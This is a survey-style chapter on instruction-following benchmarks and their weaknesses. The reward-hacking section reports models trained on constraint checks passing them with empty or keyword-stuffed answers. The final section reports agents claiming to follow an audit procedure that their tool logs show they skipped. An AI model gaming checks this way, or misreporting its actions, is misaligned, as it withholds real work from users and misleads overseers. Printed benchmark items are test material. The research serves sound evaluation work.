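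Vasileva included 444 prompts with contradictory constraints, such as a ban on the letter "e" and a requirement to include "telephone". No answer passed all the checks on any of them, as expected if the programs work. But the program that checked for code blocks only looked for the symbols that mark where a block begins and ends, so empty blocks could pass. When models passed this check, the blocks were empty 82.4% of the time.

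### Which constraints interfere with each other?

Purpura and colleagues studied interactions between constraints more directly. Their benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts for business writing, such as a marketing email for a savings account or a memo announcing a smartphone. Each prompt has one to 20 constraints from a list of 21. Programs check formatting, vocabulary and sentence length, and GPT-4o-mini judges requirements such as an appropriate tone. Its agreement rates with two human experts were 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts.

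For every pair of constraints, the researchers measured whether models tended to meet or break both together. The clearest conflict was between using a given list of keywords and keeping the text easy to read, as measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. The correlation was −0.28 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and −0.32 for Mixtral, another open model. Long keywords make a text score as harder to read, so meeting one constraint makes the other harder to meet.

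The positive correlations need more caution. The strongest that the paper discusses was 0.87 in a small DeepSeek model, between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language. But that model broke each of these constraints in only about one answer in a thousand, so the correlation depends on a handful of answers. The same judge model also graded both constraints, and may not have distinguished clearly between them.

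Vasileva found only one pair with a negative correlation, and it was very weak. This is consistent with MOSAIC's result because her benchmark excluded incompatible combinations and mostly used constraints on separate features of the text, while MOSAIC's conflict is between two constraints on word choice. Constraints seem to interfere mainly when they affect the same feature of an answer.

The two benchmarks gave different results on whether the order of constraints matters. In MOSAIC, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude models did better on those near the end. In Vasileva's test, a constraint's position hardly mattered. The two tests used different models, and MOSAIC's lists were longer, so position may matter only in long lists or for certain models. Purpura and colleagues ran their tests in November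 2025 on models that were already somewhat old, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

MOSAIC also shows that a model can follow some constraints well and others poorly. When told to write the body of the text as lists with dashes, the larger Llama model complied 98.6% of the time and the small DeepSeek model only 7.0%. Yet both almost always kept their sentences under 25 words. An average over all the constraints would hide this difference, which matters to a company whose software needs a list.

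### Constraints on one part of a document

In most of these tests, a constraint applies to the whole answer. But someone who asks for a report may want a table in one section and a word limit in another. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tests such requests by giving models a topic, an outline, and separate constraints for individual sections.

One task asks for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships. The history section must explain how the championships began and why they matter, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. The German word is "Turnier", so the model has to use the English word in a German text, which is awkward but possible. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check all of a task's constraints against one another for conflicts.

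Programs check constraints such as the language and the number of times a word appears. A judge model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, checks whether a section covers the required content, using only the part of the document to which the constraint applies. The researchers compared its judgments with human ones on 305 cases, using an F1 score averaged over acceptable and unacceptable answers. The model scored 0.73 when given only the relevant part and 0.54 when given the whole request and the complete document. With the complete document, it accepted 292 of the 305 answers, while people accepted 227.

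Even when given only the relevant part, the judge was too lenient. It accepted 45 of the 78 unacceptable answers and rejected only 6 of the 227 acceptable ones, so LIFT's scores for required content are probably too high.

The benchmark has 784 tasks, some of which have no outline and are included for comparison. All the constraints in those tasks apply to the whole document, as in IFEval. These are the average scores for some of the 17 models. A score of 1 means a model met every constraint. For tasks with an outline, following it counts for 10% of the score.

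| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Despite the high scores for sections, the documents may still have contained mistakes, because LIFT gives credit for each constraint separately and a document can have as many as 80. At a success rate of 95%, a model would break an average of one constraint in a document with 20.

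The leading models did much worse when constraints applied to the whole document, even though those tasks had far fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues looked only at tasks with ten constraints or fewer, the gap remained for all but one of the models compared. They don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that constraints on the whole document can conflict because they all apply to the same text, while an outline spreads them across sections. A rule about capital letters or language is also easier to follow for one section than for an entire document.

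DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the best models on LIFT, even though its half-life was only 3 on the Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Besides the problem with its output allowance, the two benchmarks score partial success differently. An answer that meets 19 of 20 constraints gets nearly full marks on LIFT but counts as a failure on the Constraint Saturation Evaluation.

Goldstein and colleagues also measured whether constraints in one part of a document made a model less reliable in another. They compared sections that had the same number of constraints but came from documents with more or fewer constraints elsewhere. For each step up in the benchmark's four levels of difficulty, a section's score fell by 0.4% for Kimi K3 and 1.5% for GPT-5.5, but by 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. The strongest models can therefore follow a long list of constraints fairly well when each one applies to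 its own section, while small models get worse as constraints are added elsewhere in the document.

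## Do high constraint scores hold for new constraints and new wordings?

GPT-5 met every constraint in 95.9% of IFEval's prompts when Dong and colleagues tested it, up from GPT-4's 76.9% in 2023. By July 2025, according to Pyatkin and colleagues, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. These scores could mean that models have become good at following constraints in general, or only at following IFEval's 25 types.

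### IFEval no longer separates the best models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer test questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

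IFEval fits this description. The five best commercial models in Dong and colleagues' test scored between 93.3% and 95.9%. That 2.6-point range is within the margin of error for a difference between two such scores, which is about 2.7 points with 541 prompts. Open models now do about as well. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B first among open models on IFEval, with 95.0%.

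IFEval scores from different reports aren't always comparable, partly because many current models write out their reasoning before the final answer. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a testing setup that checks both the reasoning and the answer. A model could fail a ban on commas because of a comma in its reasoning, even if its answer had none. The researchers therefore rescored two models on their final answers alone, and warned against comparing these scores with a published score that included the reasoning.

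### IFBench's held-out constraints

IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues released in July 2025, applies FLAN's method of held-out testing to constraints. It has 58 types that are not in IFEval, and the researchers wrote 29 others for training. Some came from people who described constraints they had tried with models, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. A program can check all of them. These are examples from each of the seven groups:

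| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Use a minimum number of different conjunctions |
| Ratio | Write twice as many statements as questions |
| Words | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Sentence | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the one before |
| Format | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Copy | Repeat the request with its first word changed, and don't answer it |
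| Custom | Write a 26-sentence story whose sentences start with A to Z in order |

Most of the 300 prompts combine one or two of these constraints with a real user's request. The requests come from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. People checked that each constraint made sense with its request.

The separation between training and test constraints is less strict than FLAN's. One rule, that a given keyword must be a particular word of a particular sentence, is on both lists. Other pairs are similar. A training constraint requires one palindrome and a test constraint requires ten, and both lists have a rule about copying part of the prompt, identified by character position in one list and by word position in the other. For a model trained on the 29 types, IFBench therefore partly tests variations on the training constraints.

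In 2025, models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

Newer models have closed much of this gap. LLM Stats' *IFBench* page lists Qwen3.5-27B at 76.5%, 18.5 points below its IFEval score. In late 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, these scores are averages over five runs on 294 questions, with loose scoring.

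IFBench soon stopped being useful for comparing the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its overall index of model intelligence on June 16, 2026, eleven months after the benchmark's release, because of saturation. The company still runs the test on new models.

Since July 2025, any developer has been able to read the list of 58 constraints and train a model on them. An improvement from under 50% to over 80% could therefore come from a better general ability to follow constraints or from practice on these types.

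### What happens when a model trains on constraints?

Pyatkin and colleagues studied the effect of training models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). At each step, the model writes several answers to a prompt, 16 in most of their experiments. Programs check the answers, and the training makes those that pass more likely in future. When a prompt has several constraints, an answer can earn partial credit. Because no person or judge model has to read the answers, a developer can train on as many prompts as the budget allows.

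The main experiment started from a version of Tülu 3 8B that had already learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The researchers took requests from Tülu's earlier training data and added constraints from IFEval's 25 types and their own 29 training types. The results were:

| Test | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
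| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BIG-bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The model scored 92.2 on IFEval, but it had practised those constraint types. Its IFBench score is better evidence of generalization. That score rose by 19 points, so practice on some constraints helped with others.

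After this training, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 12 points, more than a third, though the paper says that the training "slightly harms" results there. AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly ordinary requests, so the drop suggests that training on constraints made the model's everyday answers less appealing. It doesn't prove that the model became worse at following instructions, because a change in length or style could have lowered the win rate without making the answers less correct. The model kept most of its ability in mathematics and reasoning, and a small loss of knowledge, as on MMLU, would hardly explain the drop.

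The same training also worked on pretrained models without instruction tuning. The researchers had these models write out their reasoning first, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 53.7 on IFBench, compared with 45.9 when training started from the instruction-tuned version. They credit the reasoning, but these runs also allowed answers about five times as long. The first of these runs also produced a model that was close to useless as an assistant, scoring 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K, so a good IFBench score doesn't imply that a model is good at much else.

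### Have models memorized constraint types, or are the new ones harder?

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints, meaning that they have learned those types without becoming equally good at others. A plausible reason is that developers often train on artificial examples of constraints. The technical report for the model Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes building such examples from IFEval's list.

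But the gap between IFEval and IFBench isn't enough to establish overfitting, because the researchers also chose constraints that were challenging. A title in double angle brackets is easier to produce than brackets nested five levels deep, whatever a model has practised. The scores for separate groups of constraints show how much difficulty matters:

| Benchmark and group | Tülu before RLVR | Tülu after RLVR |
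|---|---|---|
| IFEval: format | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| IFEval: letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| IFEval: keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| IFEval: length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench: count | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench: format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench: sentence | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| IFBench: words | 7.0 | 48.1 |

All of IFBench's constraint groups were new to the original model, yet its scores across them ranged from 7% to 45%. Novelty can't easily explain that spread, so some of these constraints must be much harder than others.

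An experiment that changed only the numbers in IFEval's constraints gives the clearest evidence that models also learn something narrower. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a different range from the test consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range, so they had partly learned to handle particular numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the same range, and often better.

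In another experiment, closer to FLAN's design, the researchers left a whole category of IFEval constraints out of training and then tested the model on all of IFEval. They did this separately for length, keywords, letter case and format. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the score most, while leaving out letter case or format made hardly any difference.

This is weak evidence that models can learn rules about case and format from practice on other constraints, because Tülu already met 94% of the format constraints before this training and had little left to learn. Length was its weakest category. The published result is also an average over all of IFEval, including the categories that stayed in training, so it understates any failure on the missing category. A separate score for that category would have been more informative, and the FLAN paper reported such scores for its held-out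 clusters.

Training can also improve scores more on familiar constraints than on new ones. The researchers compared RLVR and DPO by training the same version of Tülu with each method, using the same prompts and constraints. RLVR beat DPO by ten points on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7) but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3), which is well within the margin of error for 300 prompts. The IFBench scores were low enough to leave room for a larger difference, so most of RLVR's advantage was limited to constraints like those in training.

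The evidence therefore points to both explanations, that IFBench's constraints are harder and that models learn some skills specific to the types and numbers they practise. How much each contributed to the 2025 gap in commercial models is unknown, because their developers don't publish the training data. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would use new constraints no harder than IFEval's.

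### Ten versions of the same prompt

IFBench changes the constraints. Dong and colleagues instead kept IFEval's constraints and varied the prompts around them. Their benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine "cousin prompts" to each of IFEval's 541 originals, three of each kind:

| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep |
| Reworded | The same request and word limit in different words |
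| With an added constraint | The original, plus a request for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs |
| With a changed constraint or task | The same blog post, but with around 450 words |

The program doesn't check the added constraint. It is there as a distraction, and the answer passes if it has at least 400 words.

The measure, reliable@k, gives credit for a group of k prompts only if the model passes all of them:

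reliable@k = 1 if all k answers pass, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark's score, reliable@10, is the average over all 541 groups. Suppose a model writes suitable posts for nine of the ten prompts about sleep, but writes 700 words when asked for around 450 in the tenth. It gets zero for the group. If it passes all ten prompts in a second group, it has passed 19 of 20 prompts, or 95%, but its reliable@10 score over the two groups is 50%.

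The table shows percentage scores for four of the 46 models Dong and colleagues tested. Each of the three middle columns combines the original prompt with its three cousins of one kind.

| Model | Original only | With reworded prompts | With added constraints | With changed constraints or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
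| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The paper reports drops of 18.3% for GPT-5 and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, relative to each model's IFEval accuracy. In absolute terms, GPT-5 lost 17.5 percentage points and Qwen3-0.6B lost 35.8.

Because this measure requires passing all ten prompts in a group, any model that sometimes fails will score lower on it, even if it handles every wording equally well. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score of 78.4% is higher because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same calculation gives 0.4%, while its actual score was 22.2%. A large drop is therefore not a sign that a model memorized the original prompts.

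The scores for smaller groups are more useful for checking this. GPT-5 passed both the original prompt and one reworded version 93.3% of the time. Given its score on the originals, its accuracy on those reworded prompts must have been between 93.3% and 97.4%, so it can't have depended much on IFEval's exact wording. Qwen3-0.6B passed both versions 47.5% of the time. When it had passed the original, it failed the reworded version about 18% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-5.

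Most models handled rewording better than the other two changes, which may make the prompt harder as well as different. "Around 450 words" leaves less room for error than "at least 400", and an extra constraint gives the model more to plan. In a preliminary test on word limits, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could also make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts it had passed, even though the new limit is slightly easier to meet.

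A language model wrote the cousin prompts, and another checked that they were valid. The checker caught 99.9% of the flawed prompts that Dong and colleagues deliberately gave it, but a single flawed prompt that it missed would make the whole group impossible to pass. GPT-5 passed 78.4% of the groups, so at least that share can be passed, but flawed prompts could still explain some of its failures.

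Many of the failures seem to come from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. When Qwen3-4B wrote three answers to each prompt, and a prompt counted as passed if any of them met the constraints, it scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B did with one answer. A developer could use this method where a program can check the constraint, but not for a request such as "keep it light-hearted".

### Answers that pass with almost no content

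A model can also raise its score by passing the program's checks while neglecting the request. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from a model trained on constraints. The prompt was a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and the answer had to include at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, five uses of "interview" and several other keywords, including "call" and "shoulder". The model only repeated the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem.

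This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the training.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied how common the problem is. They first tested leading models on IFBench and had three judge models rate each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it dealt with the request, ignoring the constraint. Models that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. All the models did well on the requests without constraints, but adding the constraints reduced quality most for the models with the highest constraint scores.

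In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation and scored 9.33 without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. IFBench's program counts that reply as a success. Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis bases its instruction-following score on IFBench's checks alone.

An explanation that uses only words of prime length will be awkward, so some loss of quality is unavoidable. But including five numbers is easy, so that constraint doesn't justify the poor quality of DeepSeek's reply.

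To see whether training was responsible, Yoon and colleagues compared published versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints and gave worse answers. That training covered other tasks too, so it isn't clear how much of the decline came from the constraints. The researchers therefore ran their own training on Qwen3 and Tülu models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the data released with IFBench. These are the averages over five setups, with GPT-5.6 Sol rating the answers:

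| Training | Constraint score on IFBench | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| RLVR with constraint checks | 44.9 | 3.0 |
| RLVR with CALIF, the researchers' correction | 34.6 | 4.6 |

Ordinary RLVR lowered answer quality in all five setups. The smallest model's answers shrank from an average of 485 tokens to 152. When asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, it replied only "config", which meets the constraint. Its answer before training had also met the constraint, and had explained the code well. Even on prompts that a model passed both before and after training, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points, compared with 2.05 on prompts that it passed only after training.

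The problem was worst for constraints on individual words, which had been hardest for the models. These constraints showed the largest gains in IFBench score and the largest losses in quality. A very short answer has few words that could break a rule about every word, so some of the apparent progress on difficult constraints came from writing less. An increase on IFBench is therefore weaker evidence of generalization than it seems, even if the constraints are new to the model.

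### What reduced the reward hacking?

Pyatkin and colleagues had already tried adding a reward model to the constraint checks. An answer that passed a constraint check earned a bonus if the reward model also rated it highly, and a penalty if it didn't. This brought Tülu's AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, close to the original 33.5. But its IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 after training on the checks alone, so adding the reward model removed about three-quarters of the gain on new constraints. The paper describes this model as only slightly worse at following constraints, which is fair for IFEval (86.1 against 92.2) but not for IFBench.

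The method that Yoon and colleagues developed, CALIF, doesn't need a second model. It uses the original model to estimate whether an answer looks like a response to the request. For an answer y to a request x, it computes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens when the prompt contains only the request, without the constraints:

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the original model and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. "Config" would be an unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so its score would be low.

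Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The scores of these two answers, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, set the limits for that prompt. If v is the share of constraints that a new answer meets, its reward is normally:

- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- v + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the answer meets at least one constraint
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

So an answer earns a bonus if it fits the request at least as well as the original model's constrained answer did. The upper limit is there because models can exploit this measure too. When the researchers simply rewarded a higher ℓ, the smallest model started writing long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its answers grew to an average of 1,677 tokens, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

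CALIF kept average answer quality at its original level, but the IFBench score rose by only 7.7 points, less than half as much as with ordinary RLVR. Some of RLVR's extra gain was presumably worthless, since it came from empty answers. Penalizing the model for departing from its original behavior worked less well than CALIF. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve the smallest model's answer quality, that model's IFBench score rose only from 22.2 to 23.0, compared with 28.8 under CALIF.

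The researchers also tested the trained models on FollowBench and two other benchmarks in which judge models check requirements that a program can't. They compared nine scores in each of the five setups with the original model's. Ordinary RLVR improved 14 of the 45 scores, and CALIF improved 40. Tülu originally met every constraint on 65.3% of FollowBench prompts, compared with 58.9% after ordinary RLVR and 67.9% after CALIF. Ordinary RLVR did best on a set of format and length constraints, the kind most similar to its training, raising Tülu's score from 51.4 to 55.4.

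## What can a response that meets every constraint still get wrong?

One IFEval prompt asks for a story told from a man's perspective, with some conversation and no more than two uses of the letter "i". The scoring program only counts the letter. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) points out that a model could therefore pass by writing a single letter.

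They also calculated that a model would score 17.55 on IFEval by answering every prompt with "AAA", not far below the 19.72 that a public leaderboard lists for GPT-2. "AAA" gets points because it has no commas, contains no forbidden words and stays under every maximum length. An IFEval score below about 20 is therefore almost no evidence of ability. A score of 95 is much better evidence, because many prompts also require long answers, particular keywords or a title. But even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model had written a story when asked for one.

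### Solving the task under constraints

A model can also write a full answer that meets its constraints and gets the task wrong. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* measures this with SustainScore, which is based on problems that have known answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers the problems without constraints, and the researchers keep only those it solves.
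2. They turn features of each correct answer into constraints. If an answer has 20 sentences and never uses the word "metal", for example, the constraints might be to write at least 18 sentences and to avoid "metal".
3. They add five of these constraints to each problem, one each on length, keywords, style, method and structure.
4. The model answers again, and the researchers count how many problems it still solves.

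As a formula, with M as the model, x as a problem and C as its constraints:

SustainScore = E[J(M(x ⊕ C))], averaged over the problems that M solved without constraints

J is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A score of 90% means the model now fails a tenth of the problems it had solved. The researchers checked 200 of the constraints by hand, and 195 fit the original answer.

They tested 21 models on mathematics, programming and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. These are some of the results:

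| Model | IFEval, single constraints met | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 94.0 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.4 | 92.2 | 62.4 | 92.1 |

GPT-4.1 mini met over 90% of IFEval's constraints but failed almost half of the programming problems it had previously solved. The DeepSeek model did worse on IFEval but still solved 92% of the programming problems it had previously solved.

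In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out how many crabs three people have together while following constraints on length, style, method and vocabulary. It wrote a long answer with neat headings and correctly found that the three people have 40, 36 and 46 crabs. It then gave the total as 86 instead of 122, and repeated the mistake in its section on verifying the answer.

Other failures have little to do with reasoning. In some, a model breaks one instruction to obey another. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function with a specified name and also use "close" in the name of a function or variable. It added "close" to the specified name, so the function had the wrong name even though its logic was correct.

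The scores also overstate the effect of constraints. Any change to a prompt can turn some correct answers into wrong ones, especially on problems the model had barely solved. The researchers tested for this by making the wording of math problems longer without adding constraints. They call the resulting drop negligible, but of the problems Qwen2.5-14B had originally solved, it solved 93.2% with the longer wording and 90.3% with constraints, so about 70% of its loss occurred without any constraints. For most of the six models in this comparison, the share was around half. The researchers didn't run the comparison on code or multi-hop questions, where the losses were largest.

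SustainScore doesn't check whether the model met the constraints, so a model that ignored them all could get a perfect score. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, met 52.8% of IFEval's constraints but still solved 95.8% of its math problems. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model met 87.4% and solved 92.8%. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may make models more robust, but this model may have ignored many of the constraints.

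In a smaller experiment, eight models were asked to solve math problems while including between one and 16 required keywords. On average, they met more than 94% of the constraints but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved without the keywords. A benchmark that checked only for the keywords would not have detected this loss, most of which came with the first five keywords.

*Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) scored constraint compliance and semantic accuracy separately, using prompts compressed to different lengths. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.193. The paper calls them "statistically orthogonal", but the p-value was 0.084, so a larger test might well find a weak relationship.

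### Requests that go against a model's habits

Most of IFEval's constraints are compatible with a good, conventional answer. *Inverse IFEval* instead uses requests that conflict with habits that models usually learn in fine-tuning, such as writing correctly and organizing advice into lists. Verbalizer manipulation did something similar with classification labels. Inverse IFEval has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and judge models grade the answers. Choosing the most accurate judge for each type of question and improving the judges' prompts raised their accuracy from 88% to 98% on answers that experts had scored.

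One question is why we stop at red lights and go at green ones. The model must answer in exactly three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third. The table gives English scores for the eight types of request:

| Type of request | o3-high | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction (noticing that the question is flawed) | 56.7 | 34.8 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 88.4 | 35.7 |
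| Code without comments | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 68.4 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 78.9 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | 70.6 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 84.6 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | 82.1 | 51.9 |
| Overall | 75.7 | 40.3 |

The Qwen model ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on this test, while o3-high was among the leaders on both. The researchers attribute the low scores to fine-tuning and report that models that reason before answering do better. But reasoning doesn't help with every type of instruction. The reasoning version of the same Qwen model scored 54.2 overall in English but only 5.9 on question correction, far below the version without reasoning. Habits from fine-tuning don't explain every result either, since the version without reasoning did slightly better than o3-high at leaving comments out of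 code.

Question correction differs from the other types because the model shouldn't follow the prompt exactly. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the question is how many they assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A helpful model would point out that none of the options is correct, and a program that accepted only the listed options would mark that response wrong.

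The researchers don't claim that such requests are useful in practice. They compare them to IQ test questions, which people don't meet in daily life either. The results are good evidence that a high rank on IFEval doesn't carry over to unusual requests, but weaker evidence that the Qwen model would disappoint an ordinary user.

### Constraints that contradict each other

IFEval's developers removed prompts with conflicting constraints, but users can write such prompts by accident. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice these conflicts and tell the user. In one prompt, the user asks for an email of exactly five sentences that begins with "I hope this message finds you well", then later asks for at least ten sentences and an opening apology. GPT-4o wrote an email without mentioning the conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out both contradictions and asked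 which version the user wanted.

A test like IFEval would give the wrong response a higher score here, because the email can earn credit for each constraint it happens to meet, while the question to the user earns almost none.

The benchmark starts from 100 requests for things like emails, stories and travel plans. GPT-4o added constraints to each request, then wrote others that contradict them, and people checked the results. In the first test, models only had to detect whether a prompt contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1 score, 91.5%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 87.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 86.6%.

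The paper compares these scores with random guessing, which gets about 49%, but this baseline is too low. About half of the prompts contain a conflict, so a model that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of about 66%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.9%, so neither did meaningfully better than always answering "yes".

In the second test, models received the conflicting prompts as ordinary requests. With one or two conflicts in the prompt, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet told the user about them in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and explaining how it had resolved the conflict itself in 9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts more often when there were more of them, in 32% of cases with one or two and 64% with five or six.

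Models can therefore often detect a conflict when someone asks about it, yet fail to mention it otherwise. The researchers tried to fix this by adding a prompt that told models to check for conflicts first and ask about any they found:

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the added prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with it | Asked when there was no conflict, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
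| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The added prompt made the models ask about real conflicts, but also about many that didn't exist. A benchmark containing only contradictory prompts would have missed these false alarms, and GPT-4o mini would have looked nearly perfect.

However, a model that doesn't point out a contradiction isn't always making a mistake. The contradictory constraint usually came at the end of the prompt, where it could look as if the user had changed their mind. Models were more likely to follow the later constraint, and a person might do the same. But a user who had forgotten the first constraint would still want to know about the conflict. The models tested are also fairly old, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

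### Instructions about how to do the work

Some instructions specify a method. For example, an auditor might tell an AI agent to open each of 50 files individually. If the agent instead runs one command that summarizes all of them, its final report may look the same. A program that checks only the final text, as IFEval's do, can't detect that the agent didn't follow the instruction.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what models said they did with logs of their tool calls, which record actions such as opening a file. The compliance gap is the difference between two rates:

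CG = VCR − ACR

The verbal compliance rate (VCR) is the share of sessions in which the model writes that it is following or will follow the procedure. The actual compliance rate (ACR) is the share in which the log shows that it did. If a model writes in each of ten sessions that it will open every file individually but never does, the gap between the two rates is 100 percentage points.

The main experiment gave six models 50 files and varied how the prompt framed the request. The table shows the percentage of files that each model opened individually, averaged over ten sessions:

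| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

The paper's main claim, a compliance rate of 0% for all six models, is true only of the first column. Even there, it is unclear how much the models failed to comply, and the paper should have printed the full prompt. If the prompt said only "check these files", there was no instruction to break. However, the models' replies usually included a promise to follow the procedure, which suggests that the prompt described it. When the prompt explicitly ruled out reading in batches, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually.

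The models' compliance also varied between tasks. They complied 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision, but only 4% of the time when they had to find and mask personal information before analyzing a document. The masking task offered no tool for processing files in batches, so a convenient shortcut can't explain the failures. Shin argues that training on human ratings rewards explanations, which raters can see, but not steps that leave no trace in the answer. The results fit this argument, but the experiments didn't vary the reward to test it.

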